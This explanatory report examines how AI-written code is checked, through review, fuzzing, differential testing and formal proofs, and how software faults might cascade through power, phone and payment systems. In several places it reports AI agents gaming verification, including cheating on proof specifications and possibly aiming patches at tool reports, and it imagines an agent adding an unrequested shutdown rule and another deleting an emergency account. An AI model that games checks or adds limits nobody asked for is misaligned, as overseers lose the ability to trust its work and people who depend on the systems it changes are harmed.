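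The test was hard because every fault in it had already got past the project's own checks, though the researchers made it easier by removing faults that a reviewer could not infer from the code alone. They did not measure how many of the faults human reviewers would find. Newer models may do better. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers but not decide which changes to accept.

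AI is often the only reviewer of AI-written code on public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. People left a recorded review on about 16% of them, though some may have read a change without commenting. An AI reviewer can also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, as described earlier.

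*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that more than 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. People also asked questions to understand the change and passed on knowledge about the system. A team that replaces human reviewers with AI loses those conversations even if the AI finds just as many bugs.

### Static analysis, fuzzing and differential testing

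Static analysis tools can follow a value through a program without running it and warn, for example, that text from a web form reaches a database command unchecked. They can cover code that rarely runs, but they look for general patterns and can miss errors specific to the program's purpose, such as charging a customer twice for the same bill. They also raise false alarms, because no tool can detect errors correctly in every possible program.

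False alarms take people's time and can change what they work on. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The change replaced a function that static analysis tools often flag, and one observer thought it was meant to reduce the number of reports rather than fix a danger. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, distinguish a hazard in the code from a risk. A flaw becomes a risk only if an attacker can reach and exploit it, which depends on the system around the code.

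Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and modify it further. Fuzzing works well for programs that read files or network messages, and it finds bugs that nobody thought to test for. But a fuzzer reaches only the situations that its test setup can create. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an example in zlib, a widely used compression library whose existing setup fed random inputs to its file functions. An AI model built a new setup and found bugs that appear only when the operating system delays the flow of data.

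A fuzzer alone would not detect the bank's double payment, because the program does not crash. An engineer would have to add a rule that stops the program if a customer pays more than the bill, and simulate a network that sometimes delivers the payment but loses the confirmation.

Differential testing runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference in output. Banks' parallel runs are a slow form of it, with real transactions as inputs. Differential testing suits translated code, which should behave exactly like the original. With randomly generated balances, it would expose the COBOL rounding error almost immediately.

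Differential testing can also reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. The bank's documents and tests didn't include the retry safeguard, but the old program still contained it. If the simulated network loses a confirmation, the old program pays once and the new one pays twice. The method misses faults that both programs share, and it doesn't show whether a difference is a mistake or an intended improvement.

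### Can AI repair the flaws it finds?

AI finds security flaws faster than it can reliably repair them. A patch can pass a program's ordinary tests without fixing the flaw, so researchers also run the original attack against the patched program. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study of 12 AI models that used this stricter test on 23 flaws in Python programs. The best model repaired five of them (21.7%).

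*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) similarly reports that only 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct, while 51.4% failed on both security and function. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.83 for keeping the program's functions working but only 0.25 for security. A team that tested only whether the program still worked would think the patches were much better than they were.

A patch can also add a new flaw. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) describes cases where repairing an ordinary bug gave attackers a way to run their own commands. Functional tests are unlikely to catch this kind of flaw. These results all predate the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

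A correct patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install it. Few of the projects that received a path-traversal patch from Akhoundali and colleagues fixed the flaw. SRLabs describes a similar problem from February 2026, after Anthropic announced that one of its models had been used to find more than 500 serious flaws. A reader checked the three published examples and found that two of the fixes were not in any release. He also suggested that the maintainers might disagree about how serious the flaws were.

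Acceptance is a poor measure of whether a patch is correct, because a busy maintainer may ignore a good patch or merge a bad one. The surge of patches in late 2026 left maintainers with even less time to tell good patches from bad ones.

### A correct proof of a wrong program

Formal verification starts with a specification of what must be true before the program runs (the preconditions) and afterwards (the postconditions). A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

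Suppose a bank wants to verify its transfer function. It writes one precondition, that the sender has enough money, and one postcondition, that the total amount of money stays the same:

```
requires amount <= before[sender]
ensures  total(after) == total(before)
```

An AI agent writes this program:

```python
after = before.copy()
after[sender] -= amount
after[referrer] += amount
```

The last line should credit the receiver. Instead, it credits the referrer, the customer who recommended the bank to the sender. When Ana sends Ben $30, the money goes to Cleo:

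| Account | Before | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (sender) | $100 | $70 | $70 |
| Ben (receiver) | $50 | $80 | $50 |
| Cleo (referrer) | $20 | $20 | $50 |
| Total | $170 | $170 | $170 |

The proof is easy. The program subtracts the amount from one account and adds it to another, so

total after = total before − amount + amount = total before

The specified property holds whichever account gets the money, so the checker accepts the proof. The proof is correct, but the specification leaves out who should be paid, and a program that did nothing would also satisfy it.

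One more clause exposes the bug:

```
ensures after[receiver] == before[receiver] + amount
```

Ben's balance must now be $80, but the program leaves it at $50, so no valid proof exists. The specification still allows a program to pay Ben from the wrong account, or to move other customers' money around at the same time. Two further clauses prevent this:

```
ensures after[sender] == before[sender] - amount
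ensures forall a :: a != sender && a != receiver ==> after[a] == before[a]
```

The second of these means that every other account stays the same.

Trying to prove the program correct now reveals a case the bank overlooked. If Ana enters her own account as the receiver, her balance must both fall by $30 and rise by $30. No program can do that, so the proof fails and the bank has to decide what should happen.

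Nothing warns the bank about negative amounts, however. If Ana sends Ben −$30, her balance rises to $130 and his falls to $20, which satisfies every clause. Ana has taken Ben's money with a program that the bank has proved correct. The bank needs two more preconditions:

```
requires sender != receiver
requires amount > 0
```

The proof now depends on the rest of the bank's software, which must never call the function with a negative amount.

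### seL4 and CompCert

Engineers built large verified systems long before AI could write proofs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers proved that its C code meets a formal specification. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the original proof effort at about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. At the same effort per line of code, the million lines that AI wrote for Bun would take about 2,300 person-years to verify.

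The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. CompCert, a C compiler, addresses the first assumption with a proof that its translation into machine code preserves the program's meaning. It took several person-years of expert work, and the proof still relies on accurate formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

### How well can AI write proofs?

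AI could make formal verification much cheaper by writing the proofs, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof no matter how the AI produced it. Researchers have tested this in two ways.

In the harder test, the AI receives a specification and has to write both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions, in Dafny, Verus and Lean, three languages that support proofs. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 43 whole projects with 2,705 specifications. It gave agents 90 minutes per project and counted a project as solved only if the agent proved every specification in it.

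In the easier test, the AI only has to prove statements that people have already written. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to prove statements about seL4. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Claude Code on Iris, a library for proving facts about programs that do several things at once, and gave it up to 30 attempts at each statement.

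| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Code and proof for given specifications, in Dafny | 82% |
| The same, in Verus | 44% |
| The same, in Lean | 27% |
| Code and proofs for a whole project, in Lean | 27 of 43 |
| Proofs only, seL4 | 52% of 660 |
| Proofs only, Iris | All 4,257 |

Dafny's rate is high partly because it finds many proof steps automatically. Progress has also been quick. On an older test in which AI completes proofs in Dafny, the best score rose from 68% to about 89% in roughly a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% Bursuc and colleagues report counts every problem that at least one model solved.

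The Iris result is the most impressive, since experts can spend days on a single proof. But experts had chosen all 4,257 statements, including the intermediate steps that make the later ones provable. Iris is public, so the model may have seen some of the human proofs in training. In Ye and colleagues' test, the best agent met 87% of the individual specifications but failed on 16 of the 43 projects. It failed mostly on specifications that depended on facts about the whole project, which it had not worked out.

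Few of these results show whether AI can write a good specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use a published method to solve standard programming problems in Dafny. The checker accepted 99.1% of the solutions to one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The model was not cheating, because the method did not ask it for postconditions, but anyone who took "verified" to mean "correct" would have been badly misled.

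They also built a system that does require every program to meet a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. The specifications for some of these were probably too weak, like the bank's first one. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification is only that the answer must be at least zero, a program that always returns zero will pass.

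### Bugs outside the proof

In early 2026, AI agents built a version of zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original, for data under a gigabyte. This guarantee is useful, but a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy it. The developers also needed zlib's existing tests to check that the new version behaved like the old one.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had another AI agent fuzz this library 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, a remarkable result for software of this kind. It found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program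 needs. kirancodes notes that earlier testing of CompCert had a similar result, with bugs in the unverified parts and none in the verified optimisation steps.

Proof checkers can have bugs too, and two checkers can fail together, just as separately written programs can. In July 2026, someone published a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Openwall (2026) reported that both Lean's checker and a separately written one, Nanoda, accepted it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug report, according to their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in the Tildes forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

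A proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI agent under pressure to get a proof accepted may look for shortcuts. In Ye and colleagues' test, graders rejected the best agent's work for cheating on about 14% of the specifications it failed.

### Load, timing and configuration

A proof covers only what the engineers describe in mathematical terms, and they often leave out the conditions in which the program runs.

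The bank's specification does not limit how long a transfer may take. Microsoft's gateway servers froze because too many tasks were waiting for one lock. A proof that the lock protected the data correctly would have been valid even on the frozen servers. Verification can even make a program slower. In a few cases, the agents that Ye and colleagues tested replaced an efficient method with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct.

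The specification also treats each transfer as a single, uninterrupted step. Suppose Ana has $100 and makes two $80 payments at the same moment. Both copies of the function could read her balance as $100 and go ahead. Each would meet the precondition based on the balance it read, but together they would spend $160. Similarly, if the service retries a transfer after a lost confirmation, each transfer meets the specification, but the customer pays twice.

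A proof that code is correct can be irrelevant if the system is misconfigured. Knight Capital could have proved its new trading function correct and still lost its money, because one server was running the old code.

Engineers can include some of these conditions in a proof. They can use Iris to reason about tasks that run at the same time, and can prove that a controller responds within a deadline on a particular processor. But the proof then relies on measurements of the equipment. No proof can establish how many customers will log in on Monday morning or whether a technician will miss a server.

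### What would people still have to read?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues that proofs should do much of the checking that people now do by reading code. He points out that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used security library, survived two years of code review. In his plan, people define what the software must do, AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker that experts can audit verifies the proof. People could also write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI would prove that its faster version always gives the same answers. The proof would cover every input, whereas differential testing compares the two programs only on the inputs tried.

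Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, that did not wait for proofs of correctness before it stopped reviewing code. Agents write, test and release the code, and people write the specifications and choose the test scenarios.

SRLabs, a security firm that sells code audits, takes the opposite view for code that handles payments, identity or access. It wants people to set the rules that the software must never break, and to have each change reviewed by someone who can explain it without relying on a tool. Aitel and Geer worry that if AI systems decide for themselves what counts as a bug, people could lose track of why the code exists, as well as how it works.

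The two sides partly agree. De Moura also expects engineers to spend more time on specifications, and he asks who should decide what "correct" means. The two sides disagree about whether people who understand the specification also need to understand the code.

Whether machine checking can replace reading the code depends partly on whether the specification is easier to understand than the code. The main guarantee for the zlib library fits in a few lines and the program is far longer, so reading the specification saves a great deal of work. The bank's transfer function has three lines of code, but its repaired specification needs at least six. Much banking software consists of similar rules and exceptions, so a complete specification could be as long as the program and just as hard to check. If an AI writes that specification and nobody studies it, the bank has only moved the oversight gap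 from the code to the specification.

Proofs can still help, because an engineer who understands the specification can predict all the behavior it covers without reading the code. But as proofs remove ordinary logical errors, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from load, timing, configuration and missing requirements. Engineers need to know how the system works to repair those failures, so machine checking does not yet make it safe for operators of critical infrastructure to stop reading their most important code.

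A bank could test whether its engineers understand a specification by asking them to describe a harmful program that would satisfy it. For the first version of the transfer specification, a good answer would be a program that pays Cleo.

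## Could these failures add up to a catastrophe?

A software failure would be a catastrophe if it cut off several essential services for days or weeks and killed many people. None of the outages described earlier did this. But most of the steps that could lead to such a failure have happened separately, and AI could make some of them more likely.

A single costly day falls well short of that threshold. On April 28, 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal affected 60 million people, and restoring power took between six and 24 hours, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. CaixaBank Research estimates from its customers' payments that Spanish households spent 34% less that day. *28A* (Carta, 2025), which uses another bank's data, finds that card spending was 14% above normal the next day.

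Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) attributes eight deaths directly to the blackout. Three members of one family died from the fumes of a generator they were running indoors to power medical equipment. A woman in Portugal died after her ventilator's battery ran out. Researchers also estimated 147 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more.

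*28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), an investigation summary from Europe's association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, attributes the blackout to problems such as poor voltage control and power plants that disconnected too early. None of the causes it lists involves AI, but the blackout shows how the loss of one service affects the others.

### What would have to happen

For an unintended bug to cause a catastrophe, four things would have to happen:

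1. Many operators run software with the same defect.
2. Something triggers the defect in most of those systems at about the same time.
3. The failures spread to services whose own software is sound.
4. Recovery takes longer than reserves of cash, fuel, water and medicine last.

A shared update, a calendar date or a surge in demand could trigger a defect in many places at once. An attacker could also trigger it, and could choose the worst moment. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University told the Los Angeles Times that if a tiny human error can bring these systems down, a targeted attack may be much easier.

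How long a reserve lasts depends on use and resupply. If an organisation holds an amount R, uses u a day and receives s a day, the reserve lasts

R / (u − s) days

as long as it uses more than it receives. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 litres of diesel and its generators burn 2,500 litres a day. Without deliveries, the fuel lasts four days. If half the usual amount arrives, it lasts eight. A failure of phones or payments therefore matters to a hospital with working generators, because the hospital may be unable to order or pay for more fuel. Frightened customers can also empty shops that would otherwise have had enough. The outages of November 2026 set off a panic-buying spree, as reported by Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*.

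### How electricity, phones and payments depend on one another

*From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) used signals from phones in Portugal to study how the Iberian blackout affected mobile networks. The share of users with no service rose from less than 0.1% to more than 10% within two hours, and to more than a third by the evening, as batteries and generators ran down. People who had lost their home internet also switched to their phones, so traffic surged just as operators were trying to save power by turning off 5G equipment, which typically draws two to three times as much power as basic 4G.

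Electronic payments also stopped, according to *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026), an account from Spain's central bank. Some cash machines ran out of banknotes, while others still had cash but no backup battery or network connection. Authorities in several countries advise people to keep €70 to €100 in cash per household member, or enough for 72 hours of essentials. In 2025, 57% of people in Spain used cash every day, so a country that relies more on cards would probably have coped worse.

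The disruption also reached places that still had electricity. Carta found that card spending fell by 7% in the Balearic Islands, the Canary Islands and Spain's two North African cities, partly because some of their digital services depended on the mainland.

Grid operators also need communications to restore power. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, reports that trouble reaching some large grid users and local network operators hampered the restoration. A payment failure would affect the grid more slowly, because a fuel supplier that knows a power company may deliver on credit for days or weeks.

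### A model of sudden collapse

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a 2010 paper by the physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, showed mathematically why mutual dependence can be dangerous. Their model has a power network and a communication network with the same number of nodes. Each power station supplies one server, and that server controls the station. If either fails, so does the other.

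In the model, some stations fail at random, and their servers fail with them. This cuts other servers off from the main body of the communication network, so those servers and their stations fail too. Those failures cut off more stations, and the process repeats until nothing else breaks away. Only the largest group of nodes still connected in both networks counts as working.

For randomly connected networks, the share of nodes still working at the end, w, is a solution of one of these equations:

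one network alone: w = p(1 − e^(−kw))

two dependent networks: w = p(1 − e^(−kw))²

where p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k is the average number of connections per node. The second equation has a square because a station must stay connected to the power network and its server must stay connected to the communication network. With four connections per node, the equations give these results:

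| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as more nodes fail. The two dependent networks hold up almost as well at first, then collapse completely when the initial failure passes about 39%. An operator who had seen them survive a 30% loss might expect a 40% loss to be only a little worse.

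Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated this with a map of the networks involved in Italy's 2003 blackout. They assumed that each server drew power from the nearest station, so the map shows a possible cascade rather than the actual sequence of failures.

### Why real grids may behave differently

The model leaves out batteries, which give operators hours to respond. It also treats any group of nodes that breaks away as dead, whereas parts of a real grid can run separately, as islands. By 15:30 on the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest, and engineers used them to rebuild the grid.

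Real grids aren't randomly connected either. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) uses data on the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.42 connections per node. Under Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, two dependent random networks need at least 2.46 connections per node to work at all. The Polish grid works, even though random networks that sparse would collapse before anything had failed.

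The most important omission is that communication networks help to stop cascades. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload one hundreds of miles away. A control centre that can see this happening can cut demand in time. Korkali and colleagues added such controls to a simulation of the Polish grid, made 5% of the nodes fail at random and compared three designs:

| What happens to communications | Effect of connecting more of the grid to them |
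|---|---|
| Batteries keep them running when the power fails | Safer |
| They may fail where the power fails | Safer |
| They may fail, and any power equipment that loses them shuts down at once | More dangerous |

Korkali and colleagues consider the dangerous design unrealistic because engineers try to keep a failure in one network from causing a failure in the other. But software determines what a device does when it loses contact, and an update can change that. Suppose a utility asks a coding agent to make its substations more secure, and the agent adds a rule that a controller must shut down if it can't confirm its identity with a central server. The rule looks cautious and passes every test in which the server responds. But it turns a safe design into the dangerous one, because the next communication failure would cut off the power.

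### Why repairs can stall

Recovery can stall when repairing a system requires that same system to be working. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators keep some black-start units, which can start without outside power. Some of these units failed to start after the Iberian blackout, according to heise online. Software has the same problem, as Microsoft's failed automatic rollback in 2020 showed.

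A bank could unknowingly make its recovery from an outage depend on the systems that have failed. Its engineers might sign in through the failed identity service, keep their repair instructions on a server they can't reach, and call colleagues over a network whose batteries have run out. An emergency account that works without the identity service would let them sign in. But a coding agent asked to simplify the sign-in system might delete that account as a duplicate, and a reviewer who didn't know its purpose might approve the deletion. If the engineers also need an online AI model to explain the code, the repair depends on the internet and the model's supplier too.

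A fault takes longer to find when nobody understands the code. A defect shared by many operators adds to the delay because they all need the same few specialists. Suppose a manufacturer has 50 engineers who can repair a failed substation controller, and each can repair four a day. If one utility loses 20 controllers, the engineers can finish in a morning. If the same defect disables 2,000 controllers at many utilities, they need ten days, more than three times as long as the recommended household cash reserve would last. The engineers could work faster by sending a repair over the network, but only if the controllers still accepted updates.

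### What stands in the way

Varied equipment limits how many systems one defect can affect. In Portugal, the mobile operators all lost mains power at the same moment, but they had different amounts of backup. At the worst point, about 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with more than 90% of DIGI's. AI could make software less varied if many vendors use the same few models, since models often made the same mistakes in the experiments described earlier. But utilities will keep relays and control systems from different manufacturers for years, and much of that software predates AI.

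Separating networks keeps a failure from spreading. During the Iberian blackout, automatic equipment disconnected Spain and Portugal from the rest of Europe, where ENTSO-E found no significant disturbance. AI could weaken this separation because companies have to connect control systems to an AI tool before it can monitor or run them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the US and Australian government agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, warns that such tools can also bypass safety processes. Herbert Lin of Stanford University sees this as part of a wider trend, and told the Los Angeles Times that people who buy more complexity are "buying more vulnerability".

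Staged rollout protects customers of one company better than it protects a whole sector. Suppose 20 banks receive the same urgent patch on a Monday, and each installs it on a few servers first and on the rest by Friday. Every bank has followed good practice, but if the patch contains a fault that appears only at the end of the month, all 20 will fail together. Regulators could ask some banks to wait, but those banks would be open to attack for longer. Banks will face this choice more often as AI finds more flaws.

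Rollback becomes less useful as newer changes pile up, as Microsoft found in November. If a team makes 50 changes a day and finds a fault 60 days after introducing it, it has made 3,000 changes in the meantime. At twice the pace, it would have made 6,000, and more of them may rely on the faulty code.

AI probably weakens slow certification less than it weakens the other barriers, because companies still have to test an aircraft or a heart monitor no matter how quickly they write its code. But certification mainly protects the devices themselves. A certified ventilator still needs electricity, and its supplier still needs working phone and payment systems to deliver spare parts.

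### Can people still take over by hand?

Manual operation is the last resort when software fails. Hospitals, for example, returned to paper records during the Microsoft outage. But people lose skills they rarely use, as the psychologist Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about factories, power plants and aircraft in which computers did the routine work and people were supposed to take over in an emergency.

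Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator can change a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched the controls for years may have lost that skill. Emergencies also require more skill than ordinary work because something has already gone wrong.

Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. In plants that people ran by hand, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that knowledge. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

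People can't solve this problem by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Automatic alarms can replace this monitoring, but she asked who would notice if the alarms failed. Twenty years later, alarms failed in an Ohio control room and nobody there noticed, which helped to cause the blackout of 2003.

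Bainbridge's most important warning was about the next generation of operators. Those who had once run a plant by hand could still draw on that experience after automation, but their successors would never acquire it. The same may happen to programmers. Many of the engineers who now supervise coding agents learned by writing and repairing code themselves. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that people who start with AI learn less, although the experiment lasted about an hour and Bainbridge was writing about changes over decades.

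Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have to step in. Managers may find that hard to accept because they bought the system partly to save on staff.

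More manual control doesn't help when a system fails faster than people can respond. In Spain, staff had to manually switch on some of the equipment that reduces excess voltage, which was far too slow for a collapse that took about 90 seconds. The investigators recommended more automation, according to heise online. Bainbridge also thought that failures within seconds require an automatic response. People are more useful in the hours that follow, when they have to decide what to restart and in what order.

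Some services can no longer be run by hand. Nurses can keep records on paper when their software fails, but bank staff can't process millions of card payments manually.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they arise from the way the system is built, not because they are common. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interacting parts.

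The Microsoft outage fits this description well, because several small problems combined and an automatic safeguard spread the overload. AI could make more systems prone to this kind of failure if it helps companies add features and connections faster than engineers can study them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply. In these high-reliability organisations, people train constantly, report small mistakes without fear of punishment and look for signs of trouble even when all seems well. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can make decisions regardless of rank.

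The two views conflict less than they seem to. Perrow claimed that serious accidents will happen eventually, while the Berkeley researchers showed that good organisations can make them rare. A clean record can't settle the matter because, by the rule given earlier, 30 years without a disaster are still compatible with an average of one every ten years.

The oversight gap makes the practical advice from the Berkeley findings harder to follow. A company can't hand decisions to the person who knows most about a fault if nobody knows the code. Drills also go out of date faster when the software changes every day.

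It is also unclear how far the findings apply to several sectors at once. Each of the organisations had managers who could order training and stop dangerous work, but nobody is in charge of the electricity, telephone and payment systems together. *When digital systems fail* (2026), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), warns that disruptions can spread between sectors faster than existing rules can manage.

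The outcome was encouraging in air traffic control, one of the Berkeley researchers' examples. When its network failed in November 2026, the authorities kept aircraft on the ground, which was expensive but safe, but a hospital or a water system can't protect people by stopping.

### What experts expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of AI risks by Bengio, Clare and many other researchers. It warns that technical failures or badly managed AI projects could have cascading effects in critical infrastructure, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. It also predicts that AI agents will make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Neither warning includes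 an estimate of how likely such harm is.

Others expect frequent disruption that society can survive. Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), writes that damaging AI incidents "may become a persistent feature of the environment". He argues that countries should judge AI by the benefits that remain after such losses, and invest in resilience. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that, by one researcher's count, the outages of November 2026 were the worst run in 13 years. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam told TechRadar that many services rely on a handful of cloud, identity and payment platforms, so a single failure can look like many separate ones. The main disruption in the major cases lasted hours or about a day.

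Small operators may be the exception. IST, a US think tank, has begun a project on small and rural providers of essential services, which often lack money and security staff. A town whose water system fails may wait longer for help than a large bank would, especially if many towns need help at the same time.

### Which links have people seen?

| Link in the chain | Has it happened? | Closest example | Did AI-written code cause it? |
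|---|---|---|---|
| Many operators share a defect | Yes | CrowdStrike's faulty update | Not according to published accounts |
| The defect is triggered in many places at once | Yes, within one supplier's product | CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365 | Not according to published accounts |
| Failure spreads between sectors | Yes | The Iberian blackout | No |
| Recovery outlasts reserves | Only for short-lived ones, such as batteries | Portugal's mobile networks | No |
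| All of these together, for days or weeks | Not in any case described here | None | No example |

The links that have occurred are strong evidence that the chain is physically possible, but weaker evidence that it could run from end to end, because they did not all occur in the same event. CrowdStrike's update affected computers in many sectors, but the grid kept running. The Iberian blackout disrupted phones and payments, but it did not start with a defect in widely shared software, and engineers restored power before most households' supplies ran out.

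The most speculative claim is that recovery could take weeks. Engineers can usually repair software without replacing machinery, an advantage over crews rebuilding after an earthquake or a storm. Engineers would lose that advantage if faulty software had physically damaged equipment or if they had to visit thousands of sites. A shortage of people who understand the code would also delay recovery, but no published case shows such a shortage extending an outage from a day to several weeks.

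None of these experts calculates a probability for the whole chain. A calculation would need to account for causes that the links share. For example, a surge of urgent patches could both make a shared defect more likely and occupy the engineers needed to repair it. Operators can measure the last link more directly. They could disconnect a copy of an important system from the internet, the usual sign-in service and any AI tools, ask the staff on duty to restore it, and compare how long the restoration takes with how long the local hospital's fuel would last.
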